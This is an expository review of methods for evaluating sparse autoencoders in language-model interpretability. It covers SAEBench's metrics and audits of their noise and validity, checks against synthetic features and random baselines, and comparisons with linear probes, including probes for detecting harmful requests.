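**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a labelled concept. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a text is in French or whether a biography describes a nurse. For each task, it averages each latent's value over the tokens of a text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a probe on these latents with 4,000 texts and measures the probe's accuracy on 1,000 others. If one latent fires throughout French texts and nowhere else, the probe can be nearly perfect with k = 1.

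The **absorption** metric keeps the first-letter spelling task from the original study of absorption, with a probe direction and a set of main latents for each letter. On each token, M is the amount of the probe's direction that the main latents add to the reconstruction, and A is the amount that other latents add. If the main latents fall short of the amount in the real activation, the token's score is

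absorption = A ÷ (A + M)

If the main latent adds 1 on the token "short" and a latent specific to "short" adds 3, the score is 0.75. SAEBench averages this score over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and counts a token as 0 if the main latents account for the whole direction.

### Disentanglement

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased probe. SAEBench trains it to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the probe learns to rely partly on gender. A second probe, trained on gender, identifies the N latents that contribute most to the gender signal. SAEBench sets these to zero and tests the biased probe on professors and nurses of both genders:

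SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) ÷ (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

The unbiased accuracy comes from a probe trained directly on profession. If the biased probe's accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 after the removal, and the unbiased probe's accuracy is 0.95, SCR is 0.5.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** doesn't need correlated labels. SAEBench trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. It then sets the N most important latents for one class to zero and measures how much accuracy each probe loses:

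TPP = average loss for the targeted class − average loss for the other classes

If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.05 on average, the result for dentists is 0.25.

**RAVEL** tests whether an analyst can change one fact and leave related facts alone. It replaces the values of some latents active on "Paris" with their values from "Tokyo", then puts the decoded result back into the language model. A learned mask determines which latents to replace. The cause score measures how often the model now outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, and the isolation score measures how often it still outputs French as the language spoken there. The final score is the average of the two.

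**Unlearning** tests whether latents can be used to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model. SAEBench finds latents that fire often on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and on unrelated subjects such as history. SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings, discards those that reduce accuracy on the unrelated questions to 99% or less, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. A combination that gives 0.7 on biology and 0.995 on the unrelated questions is therefore chosen over one that gives 0.5 and 0.97.

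### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, at three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and with L0 targets from 20 to 640. The seven designs were ReLU with an L1 penalty, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and P-anneal, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.

The designs differed clearly on loss recovered only when L0 was below 100. BatchTopK did best in that range, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Most of these differences nearly disappeared when L0 was between 100 and 500. Across the whole benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues often found it difficult to distinguish between TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU, which researchers had proposed mainly to improve reconstruction.

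At 65,000 latents and the usual L0 values, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, and the best or nearly the best on sparse probing, although their reconstruction was slightly worse than that of TopK and BatchTopK. Widening the dictionary made absorption and SCR worse for most designs, but for Matryoshka SAEs, SCR generally improved and absorption worsened only a little. Their advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts less clearly.

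No single L0 was best on every metric. Sparser codes often did better on automated interpretability, while TPP and RAVEL scores were best at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise.

In the December 2024 version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs appeared to suffer less from absorption than newer designs. In the later version, after the team adopted Anthropic's April 2024 training recipe, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The team thinks the earlier ReLU SAEs had looked good because so many of their latents were dead. The apparent difference between sparsity rules was largely an effect of poor training.

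### Running the same test five times

A benchmark should also produce nearly the same result when repeated. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (David Chanin, May 2026) examined the metrics for general SAE quality. Chanin had helped build SAEBench, including its absorption metric. The audit left out absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models. It included *sae-probes*, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets.

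The first test ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Because the SAE never changed, any difference between the scores was noise.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sae-probes*, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
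| Original sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when a researcher runs the metric once on each of two SAEs. If a single score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so a 95% test uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the familiar 1.96. The threshold is therefore

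2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

For automated interpretability, the threshold for single runs is 3.93 × 0.004, or about 0.016. If one SAE scores 0.840 and another 0.850, the gap could easily be noise. With three runs of each SAE, the same method gives a threshold of about 0.009. For TPP with N = 10, the single-run threshold is larger than the score itself.

RAVEL's final score varies much less from run to run than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Those had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, so their errors must have nearly cancelled out. Runs that changed the target fact more often apparently also disturbed other facts more often.

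### Tracking scores through training

A metric that measures quality should generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with k = 50 and k = 100, for 1.5 billion tokens each, and scored 28 snapshots of each. Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's final score all improved.

SCR and TPP often got worse. With N = 500, both fell for all four SAEs, though this setting is a somewhat unfair test. Karvonen and colleagues focused on N = 20 and warned that 500 latents are too many for a person to inspect. If an SAE represents gender with a few latents, removing 500 may also destroy information about professions. But TPP fell for all four SAEs from N = 50 upwards, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with N = 10, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. A researcher using SCR in the usual way could conclude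 that training had made these SAEs worse.

Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised language model scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the finished model, which suggested that the metric might be unreliable. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with.

### Separating four similar SAEs

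Researchers usually want to compare SAEs that differ in one setting. Chanin tested this case by training four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each with different seeds. The variants differed only in how many prefix sizes each training step sampled, from one to four. For each of 34 scores, Chanin then worked out how much of the variation came from the choice of variant, the training seed, and fluctuations between snapshots.

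The choice of variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand times. The seven were:

- squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity, which all measure how closely the SAE reconstructs activations
- the share of latents that are alive
- *sae-probes* with k = 1 and with k = 5
- RAVEL's final score

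The first three overlap so much that they are little more than one piece of evidence. Even the reliable scores gave different winners. In all three sets of runs, reconstruction was best with one sampled prefix size, whereas *sae-probes* results with k = 5 were best with two.

Repeating an evaluation on the same SAE would not make the other scores reliable. For SCR with N = 20, the training seed accounted for 68% of the variation and the choice of variant for 15%, so a researcher would have to train several SAEs of each kind. This takes a lot of computing time. Chanin's 12 Matryoshka SAEs took about 36 hours to train on one H100 processor, and evaluating snapshots in the two training experiments took another 500 to 650 hours.

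### Comparing scores with known features

A stable metric can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin tested the metrics on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations, measured how closely each SAE's decoder columns matched the true feature directions, and computed the rank correlation between this match and each benchmark score. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because they need real language.

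Sparse probing tracked the true match fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts built from features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn. It was less useful for distinguishing good SAEs from one another. With k = 16, nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average cosine similarity between an SAE's columns and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

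SCR's correlation was 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500. Even at N = 10, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at N = 10 and 0.60 at N = 500. The 0.60 result conflicts with the Gemma experiment, where TPP at N = 500 fell during training, so the evidence against N = 500 is less clear than the evidence against N = 10.

Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. Dropping them would remove two metrics that depend on an SAE's decoder directions, which several of the more stable metrics do not measure. When Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added back the wrong direction, SCR dropped from 0.21 to about zero and RAVEL's final score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Sparse probing and automated interpretability hardly changed, because they depend only on when latents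 fire. Without SCR and TPP, the only metrics in the audit that depend on the decoder directions are reconstruction and RAVEL, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B.

Both of the audit's training experiments used one layer of one language model, and its three seeds are the minimum for separating the sources of variation. The artificial data may also differ from real activations in ways that affect the results. The results from the repeated runs are the best supported, because Chanin found similar noise in SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B.

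### Why 113 datasets worked better than five

The original sparse probing metric takes its 35 tasks from only five datasets, so a few unusual tasks can change the average noticeably. *sae-probes* has 113 tasks, each from a separate dataset, so errors on individual tasks are more likely to cancel out. It also trains its probes differently, using a penalty that keeps their weights small. Cross-validation chooses the penalty strength for each task by testing several values on held-out parts of the training data, which makes a poor setting less likely to distort the result.

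It is unclear how much each change contributed. If the errors on different datasets were independent and equally large, going from five datasets to 113 would divide the noise by √(113/5), or about 4.8. On the SAE in the table, the standard deviation for k = 1 fell from 0.009 to 0.001, but for k = 5 it fell only from 0.003 to 0.002.

Adding datasets solved only part of the problem. *sae-probes* clearly separated the BatchTopK SAEs from the Matryoshka SAEs, but among the four Matryoshka variants, its scores passed the 20% test for k = 1 and 5 but not for k = 2, 10 or 16.

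### A closer look at automated interpretability

Automated interpretability scores look fairly stable in the audit because SAEBench averages them over 1,000 latents, but scores for individual latents are much less stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 latents per experiment and varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices affected scores more than the SAE's design did. The design never accounted for more than 11% of the variation.

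Detection, which is close to what SAEBench uses, was the most stable of the four scoring methods compared. Even so, when detection scores were computed on two different random choices of examples, the two sets of ten best latents overlapped about as much as chance would predict. An analyst who uses these scores to pick latents for further study may therefore be picking almost at random.

Small samples also make averages less reliable. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used SAEBench's method to study latents that stop firing when a prompt adds an adjective to a noun. It compared groups of up to 100 latents and found a weak tendency for those that stop firing to score lowest. If the noise comes mainly from sampling, the standard deviation for a group of 100 is about √10 times that for a group of 1,000, which raises the threshold for a single comparison from 0.016 to about 0.05.

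*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a different fault in fuzzing, a method in which the judge decides whether marked tokens fit a description. In stored tests on the website Neuronpedia, a rule of answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the description, had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read it. The stored tests don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks. Under a less favourable assumption about their positions, the rule's accuracy was 0.880.

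SAEBench doesn't mark tokens when it scores descriptions, so this rule can't work there. But Chen also recommends reporting every score beside the best score a judge could get without reading the description. For SAEBench, that baseline is about 0.71, which a judge gets by always answering "no". In the audit, an SAE with random weights scored 0.69 on automated interpretability, and the real SAE scored 0.79.

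### What this means for claims of progress

The papers that introduced Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mostly claimed better reconstruction, and the audit gives little reason to doubt those measurements, since squared error was the steadiest quality measure it tested. The evidence that better reconstruction means better latents is weaker. The gains in reconstruction don't seem to have improved sparse probing under difficult conditions, according to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, written by the researchers whose study *sae-probes* is based on. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when training data and compute are limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoder columns from different seeds are hardly more alike than random ones.

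The newer designs may differ in quality even though SAEBench fails to separate them, because a noisy metric can hide a real improvement as easily as it can produce a false one. Small improvements could add up to a much better SAE, but researchers can't build on each one if their metrics don't detect it.

The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than it was in 2025 but still fairly good. They led or nearly led on five SAEBench metrics, but two of these, SCR and TPP, are no longer credible at their usual settings. They led on RAVEL, which did well in Chanin's audit. Their lower absorption is the strongest evidence, even though the audit did not cover that metric. Bussmann and colleagues measured about a tenfold difference, and the training objective explains why it should occur.

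Researchers have proposed several alternatives to SAEBench's metrics. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) score latents without written descriptions, so a badly worded description can't lower a latent's score. *CE-Bench* (2025) uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories. One of its scores measures how far latents depart from their usual activity on a given subject, but it keeps only the largest departure, so a single latent can determine the result. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) test SAEs on artificial activations with known features, reasoning that a design that fails on these is unlikely to work on a real language model.

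## Checks against known answers and random baselines

Researchers also check SAEs and their metrics by training SAEs on data whose features they already know and comparing the latents with those features. In other checks, they replace part of the SAE or the language model with random numbers and see whether the scores fall.

### Artificial activations

Researchers can score an SAE trained on artificial activations by finding the decoder column closest to each true direction and recording the cosine similarity. Lee Sharkey and others used this measure in their 2022 interim report, and Korznikov and colleagues adopted it for a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Earlier toy datasets typically had about twice as many features as dimensions.

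Each activation contained 20 features on average. All features were equally common in one version of the data, while in the other their frequency ranged from 6% of activations to one in 300,000. The SAEs had a target L0 of 20 and 3,200 latents, enough to represent every true feature.

| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
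| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so this measure did not reflect that TopK had found around five times as many features as the others.

Recovering 7–9% of the features is better than it sounds, because the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%.

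The test is also unusually hard. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1. If 20 features are present with a strength of about 1, their combined interference along an absent feature's direction is typically about 0.1 × √20, or 0.45. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features will then look at least as strong as a typical present one. TopK's near-perfect result when all features are equally common shows that an SAE can still find the directions, so the other designs must have failed because of how they train. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of active latents leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

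Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, has more realistic structure and much less interference. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. The same calculation gives interference of about 0.21 times a feature's strength, so absent features rarely look present. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". Other features tend to occur together.

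Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature. They used F1, which is 1 if the latent fires exactly when the feature is present, and falls if the latent misses the feature or fires without it. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, although their reconstruction was poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal. Probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974.

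Matching pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next. They had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features even less well. They were using accidental overlaps between directions, which may be why more powerful encoders have not replaced the simple one.

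In this data, every activation is a sum of feature directions by construction, so curved features can't explain the SAEs' errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore blame the SAE designs and their training. Part of the problem is that the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as the data had features, which encourages latents to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the SAEs this narrow on purpose, because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well. But nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so a design that scores well on this data won't necessarily work well on a language model.

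The two studies also rank the designs differently. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench with k = 20, TopK had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true features, and Matryoshka came last with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't test TopK, had found Matryoshka better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They used different training settings, and their similarity score allows each latent to match only one feature. Until someone works out which difference matters, these results are weak grounds for preferring one design over another.

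### Board games and a language model with known parts

Models trained on game records offer a test of SAEs that falls between artificial activations and ordinary language. The moves determine the position on the board, so researchers can label every activation with facts such as "there is a knight on F3" and look for latents that match. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and others used this method to evaluate SAEs on chess and Othello models. Robert Huben reported the same year that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello model. A missing latent does not necessarily mean the SAE failed, though, because the model may represent the board in terms of different facts from the ones researchers labeled.

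Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a language model whose parts are known. The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule allows only eight to be active on each token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, which matches the assumption behind SAEs.

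The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. On an automated interpretability test where guessing gives 0.5, they scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer, each with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8. The SAE reconstructed the MLP's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicted it from the MLP's input. For each neuron, the team measured its similarity to the closest decoder column, then averaged these similarities across neurons. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. A dictionary of random directions would score roughly 0.24, so the SAE matched the neurons better than chance but was far from recovering them.

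The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's, even though the SAE's assumptions hold exactly here and it had the easier task of reconstructing outputs it was given. The team's explanation is that many dictionaries can reconstruct a set of outputs, but fewer can also predict them from the inputs.

The transcoder's higher similarity could come from having the same form as the layer it imitates. The team tried other values of k, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions, so that the sparsity rules no longer matched. The transcoder's similarity was still at least 1.5 times the SAE's in every case. These tests remove only part of the shared form, since a transcoder always detects directions in the input and adds directions to the output, as these neurons do. The result supports using transcoders to study MLP layers, but not the residual stream, where there is no single layer's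 computation to imitate.

### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained vectors for individual tokens and randomised everything else. They also used Pythia's weights from before training.

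For comparison, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared. This destroys the connection between the text and the activations, so no description of a latent should predict when it fires.

They scored 100 latents per SAE using fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the model that received random vectors scored close to chance. Detection scoring, which doesn't mark tokens, gave similar results. The gap between trained and randomised models was larger for small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a randomised one.

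The structure the SAEs found may have been present in the activations. A random transformer has learned nothing from text, but its activations still carry information about the current token, so a latent that fires only on "bridge" can be easy to describe and accurate.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did show this difference. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as latents became less tied to single tokens, but stayed low in random models. However, the model fed with random vectors had a consistently high spread, so the measure doesn't indicate quality.

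The chess study by Karvonen and others had given a clearer result. According to Heap and colleagues, its SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues think the data may explain the difference. In language, a meaningful concept is often tied to particular rare words, which a random network can pass along. A chess position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so its important concepts needn't appear as rare, separate inputs.

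Comparing SAEs across training runs also distinguishes trained models from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy. Latents from the random model could also score highly on automated interpretability, but they didn't recur when the team retrained the SAE with a different random seed.

### SAEs with frozen parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper with the 3,200-feature test, also keeps the language model intact and randomises the SAE instead. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

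- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder columns stay at their random starting directions, and training adjusts the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that the latents detect stay random, and training adjusts their thresholds and the decoder.

These baselines reportedly match trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 and 0.72) and causal editing, which is SAEBench's RAVEL test (0.73 and 0.72).

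The table gives more detail for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All of them except the one with a frozen decoder started from uniformly random directions. The frozen decoder's directions followed the covariance of real activations, which improved that SAE's reconstruction.

| Metric | Trained SAE | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
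| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but does worse at probing.

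Korznikov and colleagues also tested 30 comparisons for significance, covering two SAE designs, five baseline versions, and three layers in two language models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one latent, and in 20 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so some of the remaining differences may be real but too small to detect.

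The small gaps in the headline figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. By the single-run thresholds from Chanin's audit, a gap in probing with one latent should be at least 0.035 to count as evidence of a difference. The threshold for automated interpretability would rise from 0.016 to about 0.036, because Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200 latents. Both gaps are 0.03, below these thresholds, so they are not clear evidence of a difference, but they don't rule one out either.

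The editing scores at the other two layers are even less informative. An SAE that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but leaves all the related facts alone. One baseline on Llama-3-8B failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing at chance, and still scored 0.485. The trained SAEs at those two layers scored only 0.51 to 0.53, close to the baselines, because they could hardly edit anything.

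### How much a frozen SAE can still learn

All three baselines involve a lot of training, so they are weaker evidence against SAEs than untrained baselines would be. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and sparse probing depends only on that. The editing score, which depends on the decoder, fell from 0.72 to 0.55.

The frozen encoder is a better test of whether latents need to learn what to detect. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so this metric did distinguish it from the trained SAE. The probing results are more worrying. Guessing gives 0.5, the frozen encoder scored 0.64 and the trained SAE scored 0.72, so random detectors achieved over 60% of the trained SAE's improvement on guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

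The soft-frozen decoder produced the most impressive results, which depend on how restrictive a cosine limit of 0.8 is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a less than one in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 columns. A column therefore has practically no chance of pointing exactly along such a feature.

But a column can still move a long way towards one. Let w be the column's starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length one. Training can move the column to

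d = 0.8w + 0.6f

This satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The starting column nearest to a random feature would have a similarity of about 0.09 with it, and could reach 0.67 within the limit. That is close to the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for two latents to count as the same.

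Several columns can also combine to represent f more closely. If four of them move towards f in this way from unrelated starting directions, their random parts partly cancel, and their sum has a similarity of 0.83 with f. The encoder is unconstrained, so a latent can detect a feature precisely even if its decoder column represents the feature only roughly.

Korznikov and colleagues tried stricter limits too. The table adds the largest share of a new direction that each limit allows, √(1 − limit²).

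| Cosine limit | Largest new component | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| None | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The paper emphasises that probing and editing barely change between limits of 0.8 and 0.95, even though reconstruction gets worse. However, the first row suggests that learning matters a great deal for editing. Allowing even a small new component raised the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68, most of the way to the trained SAE's 0.72. The soft-frozen SAE probably edits well because its columns have learned useful directions, even though they keep most of their random starting direction.

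If a baseline and a trained SAE get the same score, that score can't show that the SAE learned more than the baseline, though it may still have done so. Korznikov and colleagues originally concluded in February 2026 that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Their revised abstract instead concludes that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, which the evidence supports much better.

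### Replies and later controls

One check is to look for effects that trained latents have and random directions lack. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) pushed the activations of three language models along the directions of SAE latents, and along random directions by the same amount. Only the SAE directions damaged the models' performance on unrelated tasks. The trained directions are therefore not interchangeable with random ones, though this doesn't show that they match features. Lee and Heimersheim also found that models react little to most random directions, which makes them a weak control.

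*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) randomised an SAE's encoder and decoder separately and counted the latents with a measurable effect on the language model. The trained SAE had 328. Randomising the decoder reduced the count to 225, while randomising the encoder raised it to 3,040 because nearly every latent then fired. A high count of latents with causal effects is therefore a poor sign of quality.

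Other researchers have looked for metrics that pass this kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs with labelled concepts and measured how well latents from an image model matched the labels. The matching scores fell sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations, whereas another metric scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones. The matching scores can't assess latents for unlabelled concepts.

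In response to Heap and colleagues, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a control for attribution graphs that compares the effect of changing a group of latents chosen for a concept with the effect of changing a random group of the same size from the same layers. If changing the chosen group has a larger effect, the number of latents and their layers can't explain the difference.

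Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, repeat the runs with several seeds, and report the gap on each metric separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one Nvidia A100 processor, so the check is practical for SAEs of this size. They haven't applied the check to transcoders or crosscoders, and don't assume the gaps would be similar.

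*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used SAE latents to detect whether a language model had been through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example responses. The change it measured was about 15.9 standard deviations away from what different random seeds would produce. When the study replaced the SAE with random directions at the same width and a similar L0, the change was 16.4 standard deviations. The detector worked without a trained SAE, so the study doesn't present the result as evidence about SAE latents. It tried only one random dictionary.

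## Tests of usefulness against simpler methods

Researchers can detect harmful requests, or change what a language model writes, without an SAE. They can train a probe on labelled activations, fine-tune the model, or write a prompt. SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so it can't show whether an SAE does a job better than these simpler methods given the same data. Three groups tested this in early 2025, and all three got mainly negative results. SAEs have done best on tasks where researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for.

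### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes that detect harmful intent in user prompts from the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a probe on the whole activation can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. They hoped a probe limited to a few SAE latents would have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence.

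The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one dataset with ordinary instructions from another. The team added jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. It also turned some harmful-looking text into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from the training data.

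The team scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and were almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

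Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on reconstructions instead of activations, AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Other possible explanations are that harmful intent doesn't reduce to a few simple concepts, and that an SAE represents accidental patterns as cleanly as relevant ones. The team was unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. The result is therefore better evidence against using SAEs to detect harmful intent than against the idea that latents match features.

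The SAE did help the team clean its data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed differences like this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test. They collected the 113 yes-or-no tasks that *sae-probes* now uses, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked latents as SAEBench's sparse probing does and gave the SAE probes the top 16 or 128. The alternatives were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers.

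Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best alternative on the test data would have been misleading, because with enough SAEs to choose from, one will do well by luck. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the practitioner's final result. Adding them can make that result worse. For example, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe that scores 0.91 in validation and 0.88 on new data over a method that scores 0.90 and 0.89.

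With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalanced data:** positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the total.
- **Mislabelled data:** up to half of the training labels were wrong. Validation scores are unreliable here, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.
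- **Shifted data:** eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first three settings, and often generalised worse than logistic regression in the fourth. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

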